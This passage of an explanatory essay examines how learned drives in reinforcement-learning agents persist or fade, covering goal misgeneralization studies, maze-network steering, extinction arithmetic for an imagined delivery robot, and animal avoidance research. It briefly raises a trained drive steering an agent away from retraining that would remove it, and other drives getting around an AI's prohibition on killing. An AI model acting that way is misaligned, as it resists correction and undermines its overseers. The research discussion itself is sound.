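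More varied training reduced the problem. In a game where the agent had to reach a coin, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Training the delivery robot on a few episodes where it sees a charger while its battery is full might help too, but probably less, because an unnecessary charge reduces the robot's expected return by 5 per cent, whereas an agent that missed the coin lost the whole reward.

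### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these maze networks more closely. The network had 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it received the whole maze as input at every step. In training, the cheese had appeared at random within the top-right five-by-five squares. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right region.

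The researchers studied what the choice depended on by using mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a *decision square*. The mouse got the cheese in 69.1 per cent of these mazes. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more, where it predicted with 83.3 per cent accuracy whether the mouse would get the cheese.

The best predictor of whether the mouse would go for the cheese was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right corner. The shorter the distance, the more likely the mouse was to go for the cheese, even though it never lay on the way to the corner. In one maze the mouse made a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner, while in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther off. Shard theory predicts this pattern, because all the mouse's past rewards had come near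 the corner.

The mouse was also less likely to get the cheese when the walk from the decision square was longer, as almost any theory would predict. Shard theory made the more distinctive prediction that the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese would also matter. If an agent simply discounts future reward, the number of steps to the cheese should affect its choice, but the straight-line distance should not. Turner had proposed testing this before the project began, and the first analysis did find an effect of straight-line distance. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, however, the effect disappeared in some of the analyses. The prediction that best separated shard theory from its rivals therefore has the weakest support of the three.

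The researchers also expected the mouse to be more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was nearer the corner. The model showed the opposite relationship, which they later attributed to a statistical artefact. They suggested a rival explanation for the main result, in which the mouse gains a little from every step spent near the corner and a fixed amount from reaching the cheese. It would then give up less by fetching cheese near the corner. They doubted that this would predict the mouse's choices well, but they hadn't ruled it out.

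A stronger argument against a single wrong goal is that going to the top-right region didn't guarantee reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese once there. Turner argues that the network must have learned more than one goal, each with more influence in some situations than in others. That description fits the behaviour better than "go to the corner" or "go to the cheese" alone.

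### Moving the cheese inside the network

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a small grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Turner's team found 11 channels whose positive values followed the cheese when they moved it. They then changed one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, giving channel 55 a large positive value at a place with no cheese, and the mouse often went there.

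This is direct evidence for the internal sense of "context". The maze on the screen stayed the same, but changing an input to later computations changed the mouse's route. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be altering the signal its gauge sends. One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motive, since it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. That objection also applies to any attempt to use such interventions as a test of motive. The result is evidence about triggers on either reading.

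Steering was unreliable when the target was away from the top right. Turner roughly estimated, without running the statistics, that changing 11 numbers would send the mouse to the top-left corner about half the time and to the bottom-right about 14 per cent of the time. *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing all the cheese channels worked better than changing channel 55 alone, and that steering became harder as the target moved away from the path between the mouse's starting square and the top-right corner. The intervention could therefore bias the mouse's route, but it couldn't reliably send the mouse to a chosen location from anywhere in the maze.

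The researchers also tested whether the 11 channels carried only the cheese's position by replacing the channels' values with values from a different maze. The mouse's action probabilities changed by an average of 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and 1.26 per cent when it was in a different place. For 11 other channels, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The difference for the first 11 channels was in the expected direction, but Turner thought it was a bit weaker than it should have been if they carried only the cheese's position.

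Among the cheese channels, channel 88 worked much like channel 55, but channel 42 affected the mouse's movements only in certain parts of the maze. Peli Grietzer, who worked on the study, suggested that each channel starts a slightly different computation that favours cheese under slightly different conditions, much as several subshards would. That arrangement may be particular to this network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up study, found that its agent chose between targets by suppressing or releasing regions of space and had not developed a specialised channel for each target.

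### Reflexes in a survival game

The maze network had no memory and only one kind of object to find. *Searching for Goals* (2025) looked for something more like planning in an agent that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which the player has to stay alive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. The agent had about 5 million parameters, could use its past observations, and trained for a billion steps.

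The study first looked for a representation of the agent's current goal. It used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the likely goals accurately, but so did probes given only the game state, since the sensible next step was often obvious. Adding the directions found by the probes to the agent's activity didn't make it pursue other goals. This is evidence against an explicit goal that linear probes could find, although the agent might have stored one in a form they miss.

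Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on a different reward, such as one for killing cows only, while penalising large changes to the weights. Copying just the most-changed weights into the original agent, sometimes as few as 500, made it do as well on the new task as the retrained copy.

*Searching for Goals* interprets these weights as goal-specific reflexes, immediate associations that become active under certain conditions, as a shard would. The study found no general mechanism for long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. This interpretation calls for some caution because the transplanted weights came from extra training on the new reward. They show how small a change can produce cow-hunting, but they don't prove that the original agent already contained a cow-hunting reflex, and the study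 calls this part of its evidence inconclusive.

If a robot's charging worked like this, its designer would have to redirect it by altering the particular associations that lead to the charger, rather than by changing one stored goal. But *Searching for Goals* cites work on another agent trained without a built-in planner that did learn to search ahead, working forwards from its current position and backwards from its goal.

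## What remains when the task or the reward ends

When the parcels stop, the company has several choices about its robot. It can leave the robot running with frozen weights, so that its experience no longer changes its policy. It can train the robot for another job, such as sorting returned goods. Or it can leave training switched on even though deliveries no longer bring reward. The robot may keep driving to its charger in every case, but for different reasons, and an onlooker can draw different conclusions from that behavior in each case.

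### A robot that no longer learns

When the weights are frozen, every learned response persists, whether strong or weak. A robot that recharged in 99 per cent of low-battery episodes at the end of training will still recharge at that rate ten years later, as long as its gauge and charger work as before. If training had stopped earlier, at 60 per cent, the rate would stay at 60 per cent. Ten years of charging would not show that the drive was strong, because no further training could have weakened it.

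A planner that charges only to make deliveries, or a network with a memory like Gwern's lever-puller, can stop charging when the parcels stop, without any change to its weights. So if the robot keeps charging, either it doesn't predict the end of the parcels or its charging doesn't depend on that prediction.

Langosco and colleagues tested their agents without further training, so the agent that gathered more keys than it could use is an early case of an agent with frozen weights pursuing a means that is no longer useful. The researchers found the same behaviour in ten training runs with different random seeds. Occasionally the agent even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen, while a chest remained unopened. This suggests that its policy responded to the appearance of a key, regardless of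 whether the key was useful.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because keys were a more frequent target than chests and still correlated with reward. They describe its apparent objective as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. But the agent had no chance to learn that the extra keys were useless. Further training might have taught it this, though probably slowly, because with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour would have reduced the value of a later chest by only about 5 per cent.

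### Training for another job

If the company retrains the robot, its weights change again, but the new training may have little to do with charging. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents keep from one task when they go on to another. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, to train agents in small mazes that each contained a single object, such as a red cross. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step.

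The objects came in three colours and four shapes, making twelve combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each combination for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

To measure an agent's preferences, the researchers put two objects in a maze and ran 100 episodes. They counted how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They repeated this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had a colour or one of two shapes that the agents had never encountered.

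Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score, like a chess rating, to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the favoured object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. That figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including many trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, and it excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects almost equally often. The result shows that the agents ranked objects fairly consistently, but a set of reflexes of different strengths could also produce a consistent ranking.

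The evidence for persistence comes from a separate comparison among the 108 agents. To see whether a first goal's colour still mattered, Brown and Young took agents whose first goal was blue and whose second was not, and compared them with agents whose training differed only in using another colour in place of blue. Blue objects scored much higher with the agents that had once trained on blue. The same pattern held for features in general, whether or not the two goals shared another feature. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour, ended up favouring crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.

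These preferences lingered even though the agents had probably learned their second task. In the training runs that Brown and Young plotted, performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. They explain the persistence with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of weights for its colour and shape. Training on an object raises the weights for its features until its value reaches a target, and does little to other weights.

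Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target value is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a blue diamond gives *blue* and *diamond* a weight of 1 each. Training on a red cross then gives *red* and *cross* 1 each, and a blue diamond is still worth 2. If the first goal is instead a red diamond, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of 1 from *red*. Training divides the remaining 1 between the cross's two features, so *red* ends at 1.5 and *cross* at 0.5, while *diamond* stays at 1. The second task has strengthened the old preference for *red*, and the new preference for *cross* has only partly formed. Brown and Young observed both effects in their agents.

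The real agents' preferences were less tidy. Shape usually influenced them more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred a gem of the right colour to a line of the right shape. Training on one feature also sometimes raised or lowered an agent's preference for a different one. The fitted model still predicted the favoured object in about 88 per cent of pairs, compared with 77 per cent for a version that used only the last stage of training, so earlier training mattered a good deal. A version that used both stages but ignored their order reached 87 per cent, so the order usually added little.

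If the delivery robot moves to a sorting bench where its battery never runs low, its new training should likewise leave much of its recharging response in place. The robot might drive straight to the charger the next time its gauge reads low. But this kind of response persists because the new training gives few chances to unlearn it. The 108 agents trained with one object in the maze at a time, so in the second stage the first goal was normally absent, and they didn't keep visiting it without reward. A robot that keeps charging for deliveries that never come does repeatedly go unrewarded.

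Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm, toy mazes and at most two stages of training, and they trained each agent from a single random seed. They hope to learn how successive stages of training shape the values of advanced AI systems, but preferences between coloured shapes are only indirect evidence about that. Algorithms that learn action values can lose a response much faster than policy-gradient methods, but Brown and Young didn't test any.

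### Training after the reward has gone

Suppose training continues in the depot but no parcels arrive. On a low battery, the invented robot can drive to its charger or wait where it is. Waiting is worth 0, and nothing useful follows a trip. Each trip now costs 0.01, for wear on the wheels. Before learning-rate scaling, the average policy-gradient update to the log-odds of recharging is

−0.01 × p(1 − p).

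When deliveries still earned reward, the average update was 0.655 × p(1 − p). The only differences are the sign and the size of the gap between the two actions' returns. To find how long a change takes, add up the updates needed at each value of p. Between even odds and a log-odds of θ, the total is approximately

(2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)) / d,

where d is the size of the gap in returns and the learning rate is 1. At a 99 per cent probability of recharging, θ is about 4.6 and the numerator about 108. Rising from 50 to 99 per cent with a gap of 0.655 therefore takes about 165 average updates. Falling back to 50 per cent with a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,800. If the battery ran low once a day, the robot would have learned to recharge in less than six months and would need nearly thirty years to get halfway to stopping.

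The decline is also very uneven:

| Average updates since the last delivery | Probability of recharging |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% |
| 5,000 | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | 84% |
| 10,800 | About 50% |

Someone who watched the robot for 5,000 updates would see almost no change and might reasonably conclude that the drive was permanent. The updates are tiny because the robot hardly ever tries the alternative, as was also the case late in the original training. More training beforehand makes the change even slower. A robot that had reached 99.9 per cent would take about 101,000 updates to return to even odds.

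The penalty for each trip matters as much as the robot's history. If the penalty were 0.1, the return to 50 per cent would take about 1,080 updates. With no penalty, recharging and waiting would both be worth 0, and the average update would be zero at every value of p, so the robot would keep recharging 99 per cent of the time, however many trips it made.

If a robot that has learned to expect a return of about 0.85 from a low battery suddenly gets almost nothing, its tendency to recharge does not weaken on average. A return below expectation makes the preceding action less likely, whether the robot recharged or waited. When waiting becomes less likely, recharging becomes more likely. The robot rarely waits, but the updates are much larger when it does, so the two effects cancel on average. Individual runs can drift either way until the critic learns to expect nothing.

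Algorithms that use the critic's estimate in place of the final return can be even slower. If the critic's estimate for a full battery is still 0.9, training treats reaching the charger as progress and keeps strengthening recharging until that estimate falls.

### A robot that stores action values

A different kind of algorithm stores an estimate of each action's return and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the robot has stored 0.855 for recharging on a low battery and 0 for waiting. After each trip, it moves its estimate for recharging one-tenth of the way towards what the trip returned. If nothing follows the trip, the return is just its cost, −0.01. After n trips the estimate is

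0.865 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.01.

The estimate falls to about 0.77 after one trip and 0.29 after ten. It drops below 0 after 43 trips, and the robot then prefers to wait. At the same rate of one low battery a day, this would take about six weeks.

The difference comes from what each robot compares a trip with. The action-value robot compares it with what it expected from that trip, so the first fruitless trips produce large errors and large corrections. The policy-gradient robot's old expectation of a successful delivery doesn't help it unlearn in this way. Once its average return has adjusted, it compares a trip with waiting, and the two differ by only 0.01.

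The figures of 10,800 and 43 are not directly comparable, though. The learning rate of 1 in the first calculation scales changes in the log-odds of an action, while the rate of 0.1 in the second is the fraction of a prediction error that each trip removes. Setting the two rates to the same number would therefore not make the comparison fairer. With a rate of 0.01, the action-value robot would need 444 trips instead of 43. The end points also differ, since the policy-gradient robot declines gradually to even odds, while the action-value robot switches as soon as one estimate falls below the other.

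The robots are better compared by how their unlearning responds to circumstances. Raising the penalty for a trip from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the policy-gradient robot unlearn ten times as fast. It only reduces the action-value robot's trips from 43 to 22, because most of that robot's correction comes from the lost reward. If trips carry no penalty, its stored value for charging shrinks towards 0 but never falls below the value of waiting. A robot that always picks the higher estimate would then keep charging forever, even though the difference soon becomes tiny. One that chose more randomly between close estimates would end up charging about half the time.

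The figure of 43 trips also holds only if nothing follows the trip. Suppose the robot counts the stored value of a full battery as part of what a trip achieves. That value starts at 0.9 and falls by a tenth each time the robot sets out fully charged and finds no parcel. The estimate for recharging then takes 62 trips to drop below 0, because finding no parcel lowers it only by first lowering the value of a full battery.

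Many agents contain both a policy and a set of value estimates, and the two can conflict. Langosco and colleagues found this in their coin game, where the coin had always been by the wall at the end of a level. When they made the wall passable, the agent's value estimates were typically highest just in front of it, but the agent kept going through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Similarly, a robot's estimate of the value of charging could collapse within weeks while its policy kept sending it to the charger.

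Predicting how long a drive will last therefore requires knowing how the robot learns and what resources a trip uses. The number of years it has kept charging is a poor substitute. Two robots with the same history of rewards and the same behaviour on the last day of deliveries could keep charging for very different lengths of time afterwards.

### Autonomy or slow extinction

Psychologists had a similar dispute about human motives in the 1930s and 1940s. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, objected to theories that explained every adult motive by a few instincts or bodily needs. He argued that motives grow out of earlier ones but can become independent of them, so that what began as a means becomes an end. A man may go to sea to earn a living, then become a wealthy banker and still crave the sea. A miser may learn thrift when he is poor and keep hoarding long after he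 becomes rich.

Allport also cited experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a habit for food while hungry often still performed it when full. Rats trained on a long path kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. In another experiment, a researcher twice put an irritating solution on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean themselves. About a month after the experiment began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them a great deal.

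He admitted that a simple conditioned reflex usually dies out when nothing reinforces it. A dog stops salivating at a bell unless food sometimes follows. But he thought that a single accident or bereavement could leave a person with a lifelong phobia, with no need for the shock to happen again. (A person who always avoids the feared thing, however, never finds out whether it is still dangerous.)

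In 1942 another American psychologist, David McClelland, replied that functional autonomy was just slow *extinction*, the gradual weakening of a response that no longer brings its reward. On this view, the old response still depends on its reward and is fading without it.

The animal evidence doesn't distinguish slow extinction from autonomy. Allport himself said that the rats used the longer path only "for a time", and that the scratching experiment did not show whether the habit was permanent. A response can also fade too slowly to notice, as with the invented robot, whose probability of recharging fell by less than one percentage point in 5,000 updates. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure whether the response weakens faster when the subject performs it more often without reward, or when performing it takes more effort.

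The banker is a weak example here because he isn't going to sea and finding it unrewarding, so extinction has had little chance to start. The miser is a harder case for McClelland's view, since he keeps hoarding day after day. A defender of slow extinction could answer that hoarding still brings the miser rewards, such as a feeling of security. That may well be true, but one can explain away any case of persistence by suggesting another hidden reward. A robot is easier to study because its designer knows exactly what has earned reward.

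A policy-gradient robot whose trips carry no penalty doesn't fit either account well. Its charging never extinguishes, however often it goes unrewarded. But the charging can be the same response to a low gauge reading that it was when there were parcels to deliver, and it continues because training no longer changes it. Allport thought that a motive selects the situations that suit it and overcomes obstacles in its way, which a simple response to a gauge would not do.

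Allport also limited his principle. The psychologist William McDougall had asked why, if a means can turn into an end, well-practised skills such as walking and dressing don't become ever stronger motives. Allport answered that a skill supplies its own motive mainly while a person is still mastering it. Someone learning to drive wants to drive, but an experienced driver usually drives to get somewhere. Lasting interests such as art and science keep motivating people because nobody ever finishes mastering them.

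Recharging 99 times in 100 looks much more like the experienced driver's skill, so by Allport's standard, reliable charging is a poor candidate for something the robot has come to seek for its own sake. His principle would fit better if the robot kept looking for new ways to stay charged, or kept improving its route to the charger when it had nowhere else to go.

### What can end a drive

The surest way to remove the drive is to train the robot in situations where charging interferes with something it gets rewarded for. Suppose its battery sometimes runs low at the sorting bench, but the bench has its own power supply. Leaving to recharge means missing an item worth 0.5, so the return is now 0.5 higher for staying. At a learning rate of 1, the probability of recharging falls from 99 to 50 per cent in about 220 average updates, compared with 10,800 when a trip reduced the return by only 0.01.

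This *overwriting* may not extend to every situation. Suppose the robot's log-odds of recharging are the sum of a constant, a weight for a low gauge and a new weight for having the bench in view. All three apply at the bench, so training there lowers them equally. By the time the robot recharges in only half of its low-battery episodes at the bench, the constant and the gauge weight together account for two-thirds of the drop in log-odds. Away from the bench, where the new weight doesn't apply, the robot would still recharge in about 82 per cent of low-battery episodes. Testing it only at the bench would make the old drive look much weaker than it was.

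Brown and Young's model has a similar limit. When the maze contains both the goal and an unrewarded object, training lowers the object's value, but the correction shrinks as the agent chooses the object less often. Some of the old preference can therefore remain once it rarely keeps the agent from reaching the goal.

*Regularisation* can weaken a drive without any unrewarded trips. It is a general name for methods that discourage extreme weights or overly rigid behaviour during training. One of them, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Suppose it reduces the robot's log-odds of recharging by a thousandth of their current value each time. This would hardly have mattered while deliveries earned reward, since the robot would still have settled at just over 99 per cent. Once the reward has gone, the same shrinkage takes recharging from 99 to 60 per cent in about 2,400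 updates, even if the trips are free. (In a network with many layers, shrinking the weights has a less direct effect on any one response.)

Another method, an entropy bonus, rewards the agent for varying its choices. Brown and Young trained their agents with one, using a coefficient of 0.01. When the delivery robot has a 99 per cent chance of choosing to recharge, a bonus of that size would discourage recharging as strongly as a penalty of 0.046 per trip, more than four times the penalty for wheel wear. This effect would disappear as the chance approached 50 per cent. Details like these, which designers usually choose for other reasons, could determine whether the drive lasts for decades or disappears much sooner.

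A drive can also stop affecting behaviour because other drives outweigh it. In the earlier example of bidding, one set of computations in a planning robot added 2 to any plan that included docking, and with no parcels the robot docked. If training adds another set that adds 3 to any plan that includes staying at the bench, the robot stays there whenever it can't do both. Docking still adds 2, so if the company takes the bench away, the robot goes back to its charger without any retraining.

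Shard theorists also expect competition to have longer-term effects. They suggest that shards capable of planning can keep an agent away from situations that trigger simpler shards, as when someone who wants to eat better walks home by a street with no sweet shop. The simpler shard then gets no reinforcement, and its share of influence falls as other shards grow. As an extreme example, suppose a robot chooses at random between its recharging drive and another drive, with equal odds at first. If training raises the log-odds of following the other drive by 4.6, the robot will follow its recharging drive only about once in a hundred times, even though the recharging computations are as strong as ever.

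A drive doesn't necessarily weaken when it stops being reinforced. If the robot never sees a low gauge reading, a policy-gradient algorithm has no low-battery choices to learn from, so it doesn't directly change the robot's response to low readings. Avoiding the trigger can even preserve a drive by preventing the unrewarded trips that might have weakened it. Shard theorists also suggest that a sufficiently sophisticated shard might steer an agent away from changes that would remove it. To do this, the agent would have to represent its own training and predict the results, which a robot that merely responds to its gauge can't do.

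Avoidance is more likely to end a drive if other training continues. At a bench with its own power supply, the robot might never see a low battery reading, but each update for sorting parcels would also apply the weight decay. After about 2,400 updates, its probability of recharging on a low battery would fall from 99 to 60 per cent, even with no trips to the charger.

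## Why damage avoidance grows less and may last longer

Unlike recharging, avoiding damage keeps the robot away from something. Suppose the depot has a narrow passage where loose shelving falls on robots, and a longer detour around it. After a few knocks, the robot learns to take the detour. Turner has argued that drives to avoid something stay simpler and more fragile than drives towards a goal. But a robot that stays out of the passage can't discover that someone has repaired the shelves, so its avoidance might last for years after the danger has gone.

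### Turner's contrast

In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Turner imagines training an AI in realistic situations where it can kill people, and penalising it whenever it does. He supposes that the AI acquires a strong shard that stops it whenever it is about to kill someone. He compares this shard with the juice-shard, which is strengthened each time it brings the baby back to juice, a process Turner calls *self-chaining*.

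A prohibition has no such loop. When it stops the AI from killing someone, the result is better than the AI predicted, which may strengthen the prohibition a little. But the prohibition doesn't lead the AI into more situations that would strengthen it. Turner therefore expects it to stay "stubby", a simple response that plays no part in the AI's longer-term planning.

Turner also thinks other drives could get around the prohibition. A drive for fast deliveries, for example, gains from any plan that uses the passage. If the robot's prohibition is triggered by the warning tape at one end, the delivery drive could come to favour entering from the other end, where there is no tape. Turner advises training an AI to protect people, not just to avoid killing them, since protecting people can chain. By the same reasoning, a designer should reward a robot for keeping itself in good repair as well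 as penalise it for knocks. Turner describes all this as his current guesses and intuitions, and doesn't give the details behind them.

One commenter noticed that if a robot can avoid penalties, it gets less practice at choosing between them than at choosing between rewards. The commenter had doubted any deep difference between reward and penalty, because a choice between two actions depends only on the gap between their returns. Suppose the robot chooses between returns of 0.8 and 0.3 at a junction near the loading bay, and between −0.2 and −0.7 at a junction near the passage. The gap is 0.5 at both, so the average policy-gradient updates are the same. But if the robot can also stay at base for a return of 0, training will lead it to the loading bay and keep it away from the passage, so it will get plenty of practice at the first choice and hardly any at the second.

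Turner replied that the symmetry holds only for optimal policies. In a policy that is still learning, he said, positive reward strengthens circuits such as "approach juice", while negative reward weakens them. This is true of an algorithm that uses raw returns, but the difference mostly disappears once a critic subtracts the expected return. At even odds the robot expects −0.45 at the junction near the passage, so a return of −0.2 strengthens the action that led to it. The commenter's point about practice still holds with a critic, and it supports Turner's contrast better than the sign of the reward does.

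### When the agent's choices matter

Another commenter, tailcalled, proposed that the important quantity is *policy-caused variance*, or how much the outcome varies with the agent's choices. Whether a baby near some juice gets it depends on what the baby does. Someone who has been told not to kill can usually stay so far from killing anyone that every available choice has the same result. But a positive drive can lack variance too. A person who always carries a juice dispenser gets juice whatever they do, and a person in a desert gets none. In both cases, reward can't reinforce one behaviour over another because every behaviour leads to the same outcome.

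The delivery robot's arithmetic agrees. If it chooses an action with probability p, and that action returns d more than the alternative, the variance due to its choice is

p(1 − p) × d²,

and the average policy-gradient update is proportional to p(1 − p) × d. Both are zero when d is zero, as with the dispenser and the desert. Because of the factor p(1 − p), avoidance nearly stops growing once it is reliable, just as recharging does. The juice-shard can keep growing because there is always juice farther away, where the baby's choices still matter.

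A third commenter asked Turner whether the prohibition on killing wouldn't chain in places where killing someone by accident is so easy that avoiding it takes skill. Turner agreed that it would become more sophisticated there. He still saw a difference, because the opportunities to avoid killing would come from the surroundings and the shard wouldn't be steering towards them, but he admitted that he couldn't quite articulate it.

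That test also puts recharging closer to a prohibition than to juice-seeking. The recharging drive can extend backwards to longer and longer journeys, as juice-seeking does, but it doesn't create the need to recharge, which arises because robots use power.

The commenter also pointed out that avoidance can require several steps. Someone who wants to avoid mouldy food may have to throw out old food, buy fresh ingredients and cook them. Damage avoidance could grow in the same way. Suppose the robot crosses a yard where forklifts come round blind corners, and each collision gives it a reward of −1. Stopping prevents 60 per cent of collisions if the robot was going fast, and 95 per cent if it had already slowed down. A robot that never stops gains nothing by slowing down first. One that stops for half the forklifts gains 0.175 per forklift on average, and one that always stops gains 0.35. So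 the better the robot becomes at stopping, the more reward it gains by slowing down beforehand. Once it slows at every corner, a route with fewer corners is faster, so it may also learn to plan its route.

Damage avoidance in the yard could therefore become quite elaborate, although the robot would never seek out forklifts. In the depot, where one turn at a junction removes all the danger, avoidance would probably stay as simple as Turner expects. Another comment on his essay describes wanting something as producing plans, and not wanting something as filtering plans that come from elsewhere. A filter is enough in the depot, but the robot also needs plans for crossing the yard safely.

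### The passage and the detour

Avoidance can last whether or not it grows. Suppose the robot stores an estimate of each route's return, −0.5 for the passage and 0.8 for the detour, and takes the route with the higher estimate. The company then repairs the shelving, which raises the passage's actual return to 0.9. The robot never enters the passage, so its estimate stays at −0.5. Each delivery by the detour returns the expected 0.8, so the robot gets no evidence that it is losing 0.1 each time.

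Now suppose the robot tries the passage on 5 per cent of its choices and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it finds. After n tries the estimate is

0.9 − 1.4 × 0.9ⁿ.

It rises to −0.36 after one try and 0.41 after ten, and passes 0.8 on the twenty-sixth. At one try in twenty choices, this takes about 520 choices. A mistake in the other direction is much easier to correct:

| What the robot believes | What is now true | How often it tries the passage | Choices before it switches routes |
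|---|---|---|---|
| Passage worth −0.5 | Worth 0.9 | Never | It never switches |
| Passage worth −0.5 | Worth 0.9 | 1% of choices | About 2,600 |
| Passage worth −0.5 | Worth 0.9 | 5% of choices | About 520 |
| Passage worth 0.9 | Worth −0.5 | Its usual route | 1 |

If a robot wrongly treats the passage as safe, it discovers the error on its next trip, and its estimate for the passage falls to 0.76, below its estimate for the detour. A robot that wrongly treats the passage as dangerous rarely enters it, so it gathers almost no evidence that could correct the mistake. Recharging resembles the first case, because the robot observes the current results of charging each time it visits the charger. The robot that stored action values stopped charging for this reason.

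This advantage depends on the algorithm. After the repair, the passage is worth 0.1 more than the detour. A policy-gradient robot that takes the detour 99 per cent of the time would lose this habit ten times faster than it lost its recharging habit when each trip lowered its return by 0.01, because the gap in returns is ten times larger. Both robots observe the outcome each time they recharge, but only the one that stores action values learns much from it.

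A robot with a good world model might avoid the problem. It could see from the entrance that the shelves had new brackets and raise its estimate without going in.

Untested avoidance isn't always a mistake, either. A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* gives the example of avoiding heroin himself. Heroin would probably strongly activate his reward circuitry, but he doesn't value it, and he has never tried it, which might change his mind. His continued avoidance protects something he cares about, while the robot that keeps avoiding the passage is acting on outdated information.

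### The dogs that kept jumping

Avoidance puzzled early psychologists because a successful response is followed by nothing. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defence, points out that unpleasant events fail to occur nearly all the time, so it is unclear how their non-occurrence could reinforce anything. Researchers first treated avoidance as a Pavlovian reflex, as when a dog lifts its paw at a signal that has come before shocks. *Avoidance learning* explains that this didn't fit because Pavlov's dogs salivated automatically and got food whether they did or not. In avoidance experiments, the experimenter usually chose a voluntary movement that cancelled the shock.

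In 1947 O. H. Mowrer proposed the *two-factor theory*, in which the animal first learns to fear the signal, and then any movement that ends the signal brings relief, which reinforces the movement. If so, avoidance should fade after the shocks stop, because the animal should lose its fear of a signal that no longer precedes a shock, and ending the signal would then bring no relief.

In 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne tested whether dogs keep avoiding a shock after it has been turned off. They trained dogs in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. Ten seconds after a signal came on, the dog received an intense shock unless it had jumped to the other side. Once the dogs had learned to jump in time, the researchers turned off the shock and ran another 200 trials. The dogs kept jumping. Like the robot on its detour, a dog that always jumps never finds out that the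 danger is gone.

Tiago Maia argued in 2010 that actor-critic models explain this persistence while keeping most of Mowrer's idea. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes these models as having a critic, which learns to predict how good or bad each situation is, and an actor, which uses changes in those predictions to learn which response to make. The critic's low estimate of the signal's value plays the role that Mowrer gave to fear.

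Some invented numbers show how the model differs from the two-factor theory. Suppose the critic's estimate is −1 for the signal and 0 for safety. The first successful jump turns out better than predicted by 1, which strengthens jumping and moves the estimate for the signal a tenth of the way towards 0. The next jump is therefore better than predicted by 0.9, the one after by 0.81, and so on. These amounts can never add up to more than 10, and jumping gets 99 per cent of its possible strengthening in the first 44 jumps. Later jumps add almost nothing, but they don't weaken the response either, because the actor weakens a response only when the result is worse than predicted. In the two-factor theory, fear is needed to keep the jumping going, while in the actor-critic model jumping keeps its strength as long as nothing goes wrong.

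The model also fits a finding that was a problem for Mowrer's theory. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* notes that the strength of avoidance doesn't correlate with how much fear an animal shows. A dog modeled as an actor-critic can jump reliably even when its critic assigns the signal a value close to 0.

This arithmetic partly supports Turner. Successful avoidance reduces the surprise that strengthens the response, so the response soon stops growing. But the arithmetic also suggests that a response that has stopped growing need not be fragile. This persistence isn't unique to avoidance, since a policy-gradient robot also keeps going to its charger indefinitely if the trips carry no penalty.

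### Prohibitions in animals

The dogs are an imperfect test of Turner's claim because they had learned to perform an action. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, distinguishes active avoidance, such as running down an alley within five seconds to escape a shock, from passive avoidance, such as staying in the start box because the alley now gives shocks. Turner's prohibition and staying out of the passage are both passive avoidance.

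The animal evidence closest to the passage comes from a 1943 experiment by Whiting and Mowrer, which Solomon describes. They rewarded animals with food for taking one route, then punished them for taking it. When the animals stopped, the researchers provided another rewarded route, and the animals never used the old one again. Solomon thought a rewarded alternative could make the effect of even a weak punishment last a very long time. In preliminary observations, his laboratory swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. The puppies starved to death when horsemeat was later the only food they had.

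Turner expects an agent's other drives to lead it around a prohibition, but the puppies obeyed theirs even when extremely hungry. Solomon gives this observation only a sentence or two, though, and other results fit Turner's expectation better. In many experiments, punishment suppressed a response only for a while. Most of these experiments gave the animal no other way to reach its goal, and the response's recovery then depended on how hungry the animal was and how severe the punishment had been. As researchers raised the shock from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, its effect went from rousing the animal to suppressing the response with no observable recovery. A prohibition seems to last best when the agent can obey it and still largely satisfy its other drives, as the detour allows.

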